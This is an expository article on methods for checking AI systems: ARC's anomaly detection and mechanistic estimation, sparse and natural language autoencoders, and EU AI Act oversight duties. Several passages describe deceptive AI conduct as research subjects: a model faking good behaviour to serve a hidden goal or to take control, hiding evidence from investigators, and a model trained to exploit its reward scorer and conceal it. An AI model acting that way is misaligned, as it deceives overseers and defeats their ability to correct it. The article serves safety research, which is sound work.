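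Suppose a clever fake deceives the human labelers in 10 of 10,000 training cases. The honest reporter matches 9,990 labels, while the one that imitates human beliefs matches all 10,000, so training would slightly favor the imitator. If people label every case correctly, the labels favor neither reporter, as in the ally-and-rival experiment. More careful labeling doesn't solve the problem if the system can foresee thefts that no person could detect from the footage.

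Nobody knows which reporter ordinary training would produce. For small artificial worlds, ARC sees little reason to expect the imitator to be easier to learn. ARC is concerned about systems that represent the world very differently from us, because translating from such a system might be much harder than predicting what people think.

### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't need the reporter. The method starts with a trusted set of cases in which the footage shows the diamond and people are sure that it was really there. It then finds an explanation of why the network predicts a diamond in these cases. When the network predicts a diamond in a new case, the method checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and flags the case if it doesn't.

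In a network that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even if the copy were perfect atom for atom, the explanation would be different, because atoms normally stay in place when nothing disturbs them much, and the thief disturbed them. ARC suggests that if someone's actions left the normal reason fully intact, it would be fair to say that they hadn't stolen the diamond.

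A toy network shows why nobody has to understand the explanation. Suppose the network computes two internal numbers, a and b, and predicts a diamond whenever either is 1. Its users don't know that a is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and b is 1 when a photograph of it covers the camera lens. In all the trusted cases b is 0, so a alone explains the output.

| New case | a | b | Output explained by a alone | Actual output | Verdict |
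|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | 1 | 0 | diamond | diamond | accept |
| Photograph over the lens | 0 | 1 | no diamond | diamond | flag |

The check works without any labels for a and b. Unlike ordinary methods for spotting unusual inputs, it looks at whether the network handles a case in an unusual way, which can happen with an ordinary picture and may not happen with a strange one. ARC calls the method *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

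ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well only while doing so serves a hidden goal. During training, such a model might give accurate answers because it expects to be shut down otherwise. Its answers vary from case to case because its beliefs about the world vary. If it later starts lying to help a rebellion, its answers depend on strategy instead, so the old explanation no longer covers them. The overseers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that in some situations a shutdown would itself be a disaster, or people couldn't work out the right answer to the flagged case.

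The check shows only whether an output arose in the same way as in the trusted cases. If the trusted set includes a theft that nobody noticed, similar thefts may count as normal. The explanation also has to be detailed enough. "This system is good at keeping the diamond on camera" explains successful tampering as well as it explains the footage in the trusted cases.

### Best guesses in place of proofs

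All this requires a precise definition of an explanation. A proof would qualify, but ARC concluded from the compact-proofs experiment that proofs about large networks are out of reach. Its alternative is the *heuristic explanation*, an argument in which the parts of a computation are assumed to be unrelated until someone points out a relation, and the best guess is then revised to account for it. A program that works with heuristic explanations returns an estimate, rather than accepting or rejecting a statement as a proof checker does.

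Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), which is about 1 in 14 near a million. To estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, like 11 and 13, one can start by assuming that whether n is prime has nothing to do with whether n + 2 is prime. Then one can add the relations between them:

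| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| Nothing: n and n + 2 are unrelated | 6,247 |
| If n is odd, so is n + 2 | 12,494 |
| The same kind of relation for multiples of 3 | 9,370 |
| The same for all larger primes | 8,248 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final guess is within 1% of the truth and required no counting of pairs. But the second guess is much worse than the first, even though the relation it adds is real, so a search that stops early can be more misleading than no search at all. ARC calls heuristic explanations "defeasible", meaning that new information can overturn their conclusions, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover later. ARC hopes to make these explanations dependable by searching thoroughly for structure.

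Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote an explanation of this kind for the small network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the proof that went through combinations of three numbers, but it approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

### Surprise accounting

A network might have many possible explanations, so ARC needs a way to compare them. It has proposed scoring each explanation by how surprising the network's behavior remains given that explanation, plus a penalty for the explanation itself, both measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10.

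> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts in it that are true by coincidence. If this surprise didn't count against an explanation, anyone could "explain" a behavior by listing every case.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each of which is TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. In the top half of the circuit, four gates combine the eight inputs in pairs, two more gates combine those results, and a seventh gate combines the last two. NOT gates are scattered along the connections. The bottom half has the same shape and the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE whatever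 the inputs are.

**No explanation.** Eight binary inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, getting TRUE for all 256 would carry 256 bits of surprise.

**The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. Each TRUE therefore carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and all 256 carry 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND adds 1 bit, for a total of 107.25. This fact removes more than half of the surprise, but it is far from a proof, because a random circuit ending in an OR gate would usually output FALSE for some inputs.

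Wherever an original input enters the top half through a NOT gate, it enters the bottom half without one, and vice versa, so the two halves start from exactly opposite values. At every later connection, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. If a gate in the top half is an AND and its counterpart in the bottom half is an OR, their outputs are again exact opposites. If both are ANDs, their outputs agree half the time, since "a and b" matches "not a and not b" in two of the four cases. Nobody has yet checked which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, so the best guess is that each layer halves the tendency to be opposite.

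The correlation between the halves goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125. This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE. The chance that the gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. But the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and adds 15 bits, so the total falls only to 107.17 bits.

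The AND and OR gates are also paired, with every AND in the top half matched to an OR in the bottom half and every OR to an AND. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The two halves are now exact opposites throughout, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE. Since no surprise remains, the explanation is now a proof.

| The explanation so far | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total in bits |
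|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC knows that no better explanation is available because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its exact opposite, which fixed 23 binary choices. When the total surprise matches the amount of deliberate design, as it does here, there is no reason to look further. For a trained network, the corresponding amount would be the work that training did to produce the behavior, which is much harder to measure.

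The third row of the table shows why the search could be hard for a computer. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, so by itself it is almost worthless. Someone who noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates first would have added 7 bits and saved none, raising the total to 114.25. The two patterns are valuable only together. ARC wants to find explanations by gradient descent, the method of many small improvements used to train networks. Such a method can easily miss a discovery if the saving comes only at the end.

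### Experiments with quirky models

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, tested simpler forms of anomaly detection. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The rule of thumb often gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used. The researchers gave each detector only Alice cases in advance, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob cases.

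Most of the detectors measured how far a new case's activations were from those of the trusted cases, allowing for how much each activation normally varies. For example, a value of 9 is suspicious if that activation is always between 4 and 6 in the trusted cases, but not if it ranges from −20 to 20. At first EleutherAI got an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple method.

But the trusted prompts all contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well just by noticing that the word was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for each character. The trusted cases used four of Alice's names and easy questions, while the test used other names and hard questions. Detection got worse, or at least no better, on every task but one. These are some of the average AUROCs across the detectors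 they tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Adding numbers | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On the last two tasks, Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob, but the detectors did little or no better than guessing. The population task also had a flaw, because the correct answer was nearly always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave work on the methods a lower priority.

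Some of the detectors were closer to ARC's idea, in that they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer instead of using the activations directly. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat methods that used only activations. They did detect somewhat different cases, and occasionally did better than chance where the activation-based methods failed.

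None of these detectors used a heuristic explanation, so the results don't refute ARC's plan. They count against the simpler hope that when a model answers for an unusual reason, its activations will be unusual enough for standard statistical tests to detect.

### Predicting a network without running it

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a goal that is easier to measure. Developers normally estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million tests have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) try to beat random sampling by working from the network's weights. They call their guiding belief the *matching sampling principle*. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes it as the idea that a method that uses the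 network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

A single unit of a network shows how such a method works. Suppose its input is 3x + 4y, where x and y follow bell curves centered on 0 with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1. The unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The goal is to find its average output. If x and y are unrelated, the variances of 3x and 4y add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the input has a standard deviation of 5. For a bell curve centered on 0, the average output is about 0.4 times the input's standard deviation, or 2.0. This calculation uses no test inputs, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

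The estimate depends on the assumption that x and y are unrelated. If y always equals x, the input is 7x and the average output is 2.8. If y always equals −x, the input is −x and the average output is 0.4.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported doing this for whole networks with random weights, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. (An MLP is a simple network made of layers.) The method uses an approximate description of all the numbers in one layer to work out a description of the next, and tracks the main ways in which the numbers differ from unrelated bell curves. The paper reports that the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In some cases it was as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

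The results for rare events matter more for safety. Sampling is useless for estimating the probability of events so rare that they are unlikely to appear in the samples. With the computation needed for 10,000 samples, ARC's method could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 30%.

These networks are untrained, however, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards them only as a starting point. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that even for random networks, the methods break down as the number of layers grows. The contest offers prizes for improvements, and its first full round raised the number of layers from 8 to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC has also matched the performance of sampling on several problems outside neural networks, such as counting the solutions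 to random logic puzzles, according to its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

In a trained network, the weights are full of relations like "y always equals x", and the estimator needs to be told which ones matter. ARC calls this information advice, and it now fills the role of the explanation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, sets out how the pieces are supposed to fit together:

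1. Monitor training and detect structure as training adds it to the model.
2. Turn that structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will get, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower this probability.

If this worked, developers could reduce the risk of a disaster that had never occurred in any test.

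People would still have to say what counts as a catastrophe. Neyman and colleagues suggest using a group of language models that investigate each output at length. The estimate would then cover only what that group would recognize as catastrophic. In a discussion with readers of *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who founded the center and came back that year to run it, says that an explanation of a chess program wouldn't teach anyone chess or ever produce the statement "this program isn't trying to win". But it would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game if the program wasn't trying.

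Similarly, overseers could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to turn up something terrible. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model could hide the evidence from any investigation, which is the diamond problem again. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would give people most of what they want from the method, but calls this "still far from bulletproof".

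### Harmless surprises and hidden relations

Even with perfect explanations, anomaly detection can raise false alarms, because many new things are harmless. Suppose all the trusted footage of the vault is from daytime, and at night the cameras switch to infrared. The network might predict infrared images with parts it never used in the trusted cases. The check would then raise an alarm every night even though the diamond was safe, and the guards would soon learn to ignore it.

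ARC answers that the check should react to new reasons, not new inputs, so it would pass a night image that the network handles in the usual way. False alarms also take effort to review but don't reduce safety, as long as someone can review them. Both points are fair, but they don't fully solve the problem. The natural remedy is to add night footage to the trusted set, but people can do that only for cases where they can tell that nothing is wrong, and the check is supposed to be most useful where they can't. In EleutherAI's experiment, detectors that had looked excellent became much less reliable after similarly harmless changes, namely new names and harder questions.

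It is also a serious weakness that an explanation can be overturned when someone finds more structure. The estimate of 12,494 prime pairs used only true facts and was off by more than half. A low estimated risk of catastrophe could be wrong in the same way, with no limit on the size of the error. ARC accepts this in exchange for having any estimate at all for a large network. That is reasonable if the alternative is random testing, which is no better at ruling out rare disasters. But such an estimate isn't a guarantee of the kind Freivalds' test provides.

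Training makes this weakness worse because, as with probes, training the model against the estimate (the last step in Winer's list) could lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In the example with x and y, training could leave the estimate at 2.0 while the true average rose to 2.8. ARC's defense is to update the advice along with the model at every step. Similar updates helped a great deal with probes, but nobody can yet test the idea for mechanistic estimates because no estimator works on trained networks in general.

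### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Christiano describes the program as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely correct, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists mostly work on this assumption, and they have nearly always eventually explained the surprising things they found.

ARC has tried to state part of the idea precisely as the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. Roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be an enormous coincidence in a random one, then a fast program given the right advice should be able to recognize that the circuit is special. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain random neural networks as a good setting for the conjecture, because their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. A pattern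 in those outputs would therefore need an explanation.

Some of a network's behavior, however, can't be explained by the network alone. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the text it learned from does, and an explanation has to take such facts as given. But if an explanation could also assume that "this model behaves well when asked", it would be worthless as a check. ARC hopes that searching for the simplest facts would separate what an explanation may assume from what it must explain, since a pair of names is a simple fact and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. One of the goals Christiano lists is to separate what a model has learned about the world from how it uses that information, and ARC hasn't yet shown that this can be done.

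The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than producing the behavior. If gradient descent can build a network with a trillion weights, perhaps it can build the explanation alongside it. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts it at less than even odds. The results so far support his caution, since he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks in its test collection, some of which have at most a few hundred weights.

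Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at fully understanding how its networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior that they don't put into words. Lindsey explains the change mainly by urgent needs, so it doesn't show that full explanations are impossible.

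Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to answer questions about the models' behavior that can't be answered by sampling. He considers the attempt worthwhile because he thinks existing safety methods have a 20 to 30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as the most promising backup. Allowing for the low odds, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

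## Features that nobody can name

ARC is looking for complete explanations of networks. A more modest approach is to break a model's activations into parts called features and work out what each one responds to. A feature is a direction in activation space, found by an algorithm, that is active on some inputs and not others. Some features have an obvious meaning, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Many have no meaning that anyone can see, but they can still be useful.

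### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one tends to be high for many unrelated inputs. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers at a layer, so the concepts overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network designed to separate them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied one that turns the 3,584 numbers at one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of such features are active at a time.

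An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, which gives a list of strengths z. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation x. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe first, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

> ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

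The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the network from using many features at once. Developers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, it could describe the activation (3.1, 4) in two ways:

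| Description | Approximation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 of a and 4 of b | (3.1, 4) | 0 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| 5.06 of c | (3.04, 4.05) | 0.006 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

Training favors the second description, which uses one feature instead of two and is slightly wrong. Neither term depends on whether c means anything to a person. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy the training just as well.

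### Labels, and what they leave out

People label the features afterward. Because there are so many, they usually have a language model compare texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and describe what the first group has in common. A model then uses this description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the label's score depends on how often these predictions are right.

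Kim and colleagues had three experts assess the labels of Gemma features. Each expert categorized only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384, often wrongly. By these rough estimates, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained and 43 to 46% had no coherent pattern. Most of the rest had a pattern that the labels missed. Automatic scores alone would have made the labels look better. In a more careful review of 233 features, 58% of those with no pattern counted as well explained by their automatic scores.

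Even a label that fits the examples can mislead. One Gemma feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for gaps like this without using labels. They had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's known examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges found most of the failures indistinguishable from real examples, so flaws in the new texts don't explain the result. A feature labeled "harmful requests" could therefore be inactive on many harmful requests. These gaps were worse, on average, in autoencoders with more features.

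Some of each activation doesn't fit into any feature, and researchers call this part "dark matter". *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text explained about 15 to 20% more of the variation in activations than comparable general ones. An autoencoder can explain at most 100% of the variation, so the general ones must have left at least 13% unexplained. Missing features seem to account for much of the gap. The paper cites an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. An overseer who finds no feature for deception therefore has only weak evidence that the model has no concept of it.

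### Three uses for a feature without a name

Suppose a company wants to predict which conversations its users will complain about. A program picks the ten features that best predicted past complaints, but nobody knows what the features stand for. The company can still measure how well they predict complaints in conversations it held back, and how much worse the predictions get when it removes any one feature.

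As with a probe, good scores don't show whether a feature tracks the cause of the complaints or only something that accompanied it, and an unnamed feature has no label to help tell which. Šekrst and Geld mention an image classifier that recognized horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. A feature for the tag would have passed every test on pictures from that collection, but anyone who knew what it stood for would have rejected it.

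A developer can compare two versions of a model by giving both the same prompts and counting how often each feature is active in their replies. If a feature is active in 20 of 1,000 replies from the old version and 90 of 1,000 from the new one, a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the developer is comparing 16,384 features, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 164 of them even if nothing had changed, so the developer should confirm each difference on new prompts.

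None of this requires a label, but none of it shows whether the new version has become more polite or more manipulative. To decide whether to release it, someone has to read the replies and work out what has changed. Peng and colleagues mention a study that used features to compare two language models of different sizes. It found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought to test for.

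**Finding cases worth reading.** An auditor with a million transcripts could read the 1,000 in which some feature is most active. If they find problems in 200 of these, but in only 10 of 1,000 chosen at random, the feature is a good guide to what to read. This holds even if nobody knows what the feature means, because the auditor identifies problems by reading the transcripts.

The random sample also shows how much the feature misses. It suggests that about 10,000 of the million transcripts have problems, and the feature led the auditor to 200 of them. The auditor couldn't have estimated the total from the flagged transcripts alone, and without a label for the feature, they have little idea what kinds of problems the other 9,800 have.

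### Known and unknown concepts

These uses fit an argument that Peng and colleagues made in 2025, when many researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had just made work on them a lower priority. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used features did no better than those that used raw activations. In another evaluation, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching feature.

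Peng and colleagues noticed that in all these tests the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. Other methods work well for a known concept, and a feature-based detector is at a disadvantage because the features hold less information than the activations they came from. But when people don't know what they are looking for, they can't write a prompt or label examples for it. Sparse autoencoders give them a long list of candidates to search. One study used sparse autoencoders to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers will engage, and this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did.

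By the same argument, an unreliable feature can be good enough for discovery. Once someone suspects that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the feature. But this safeguard only works if someone can put the concept into words. An unnamed feature can suggest which cases to read, but nobody can replace it with an independent test of the same concept.

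Acting directly on features is riskier. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's best-known experiments on the open model Llama 3.1. They could change the model's output by turning features up, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They advise putting less effort into interpreting a model's internals and more into predicting and controlling its output reliably. An overseer who followed this advice would give more weight to a feature's measured performance than to its label.

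### Recognizing a pattern without describing it

A feature may lack a good label because nobody can sum it up in a sentence, even though people can see what its examples have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore propose, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, calling a feature interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if they can't say how.

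In the test, a person sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 105 features from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 64%. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for only one in seven. The human participants were the researchers, who may be better at this than most people, but an AI judge's scores correlated closely with theirs.

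People can understand a feature to some degree without being able to name it, just as they know a friend's voice without being able to describe it. Someone who can sort new examples correctly has learned something general about the feature, and that is enough to tell whether a new transcript shows it too.

Someone can pass the test with only a vague idea of the feature, though. The odd text out comes from the examples of other features, so it may be about something else entirely. Given four medical texts and one about football, anyone would pick the football text, whether the feature stands for meningitis, hospitals or medicine in general.

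Sorting also leaves out what the model does with the feature. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition under which part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears and changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. The sorting test checks only the first condition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set an even higher standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, which is different from trusting a source because it has been right before. By that standard, a person who can sort a feature's examples recognizes the feature but doesn't yet understand why the model behaves as it does.

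### Turning activations into English

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces a readable description of any activation, without a list of features or a separate labeling step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original. The English text serves the same function as the list z in a sparse autoencoder.

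The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

> 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and using the text reduces it to 3, the fraction of variation explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of English capture most of the variation in thousands of numbers.

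Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. A private code would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

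The verbalizer's text also contains false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same as the reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

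Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction can't settle the matter. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs to know which activation it is, and a text can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. They imagine one that occurs around words like "sorry", when a model is about to soften bad news. In the simplest case, where the second half of each description adds nothing to the reconstruction, all three of these would score the same:

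| Description | Identifies the activation | Account of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs with "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is softening bad news | yes | true |
| Occurs with "sorry" and "unfortunately" | yes | none |
| Occurs with "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is guessing the reader's social class | yes | false |

An experiment on the model could show whether a feature plays a part in finding an answer. In Šekrst and Geld's example, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would have been very surprising if the feature had played no part.

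Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a rhyme. Their text suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". They changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in many trials. This is good evidence that the activation affected the choice of rhyme, but it comes from the experiment, not the reconstruction score.

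Later work has found the same weakness in the score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims, one at a time, in texts from a publicly released autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction detectably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the real share is probably higher, but most of the score seemed to come from the general topic. In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew the truth exactly, the two halves of the autoencoder also developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use that wording.

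Training for longer doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that some scores on tests of useful information fell while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims made its texts more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague. A language model set the reward by comparing claims with the passage the activations came from, but this comparison can't confirm claims about what the model under study was thinking.

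### Readable text as a source of leads

Despite these problems, the texts have proved useful in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a Claude model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

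In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

The method can also name the difference between two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word for most of the models from the difference between each model's activations and those of the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an objection to all such methods, which is that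 a verbalizer may just rewrite the text the model is processing. Copying can't explain how the method recovered a word that never appears in the text, though a good guess from the hints might.

The claims overseers care about most are the hardest to confirm. The texts often suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested when it hadn't said so. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, these suggestions tended to become less common, as one would expect if Claude did suspect a test. But Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activations only reflected how artificial the prompts looked. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly to find out which explanation is right.

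Readability therefore doesn't show whether something has been checked. Researchers may have measured how well a feature finds bad transcripts even though nobody can name it, but never have run a test that could disprove a clear English sentence about a model's intentions.

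## What human overseers must still understand

When a check accepts or rejects something, someone has to decide what to do, and that person often built neither the AI system nor the check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what people overseeing "high-risk" AI should be able to do. This category includes uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

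### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that buys software to assess loan applications is a deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the deployer's overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
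2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias);
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first duty concerns capacities and limitations, which error rates can describe. For example, Google's chosen probe missed far more attacks when they were spread over a conversation. Someone can know this important limit without being able to interpret the probe's weights. A check that no human understands can also do much of the monitoring.

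Overseers can't hand the second duty to a check, because it concerns their own habits. Adding a check may make those habits worse, since it gives people another machine to rely on. Someone who has seen a check pass 500 times in a row will probably stop asking what it measures.

Interpreting the output is the hardest duty to meet with an unreadable check. If it requires knowing why the system produced a particular output, a probe's score doesn't help. Even if it only requires knowing what the output means, the overseer may need to know a lot. For example, a neural network trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the records, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who took the low score to mean "safe to send home" would have made a dangerous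 mistake. To avoid it, the doctor needed to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, not how the network calculated the score.

The last two duties, stopping the system and overruling the check, are mostly about power. A check can warn an overseer to use the stop button, and a program can even press it. A proof could show that the system always halts in a certain state, but a person must judge whether that state is safe. For example, a car that halts in the fast lane is still in danger. An overseer who wants to overrule the check needs evidence from another source.

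Article 14 also has a rule that no automatic check can satisfy. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. Requiring two people makes sense for faces, which people can compare themselves. But if the system used a pattern in the way people walk that nobody could see, the two people would have to confirm matches they couldn't judge.

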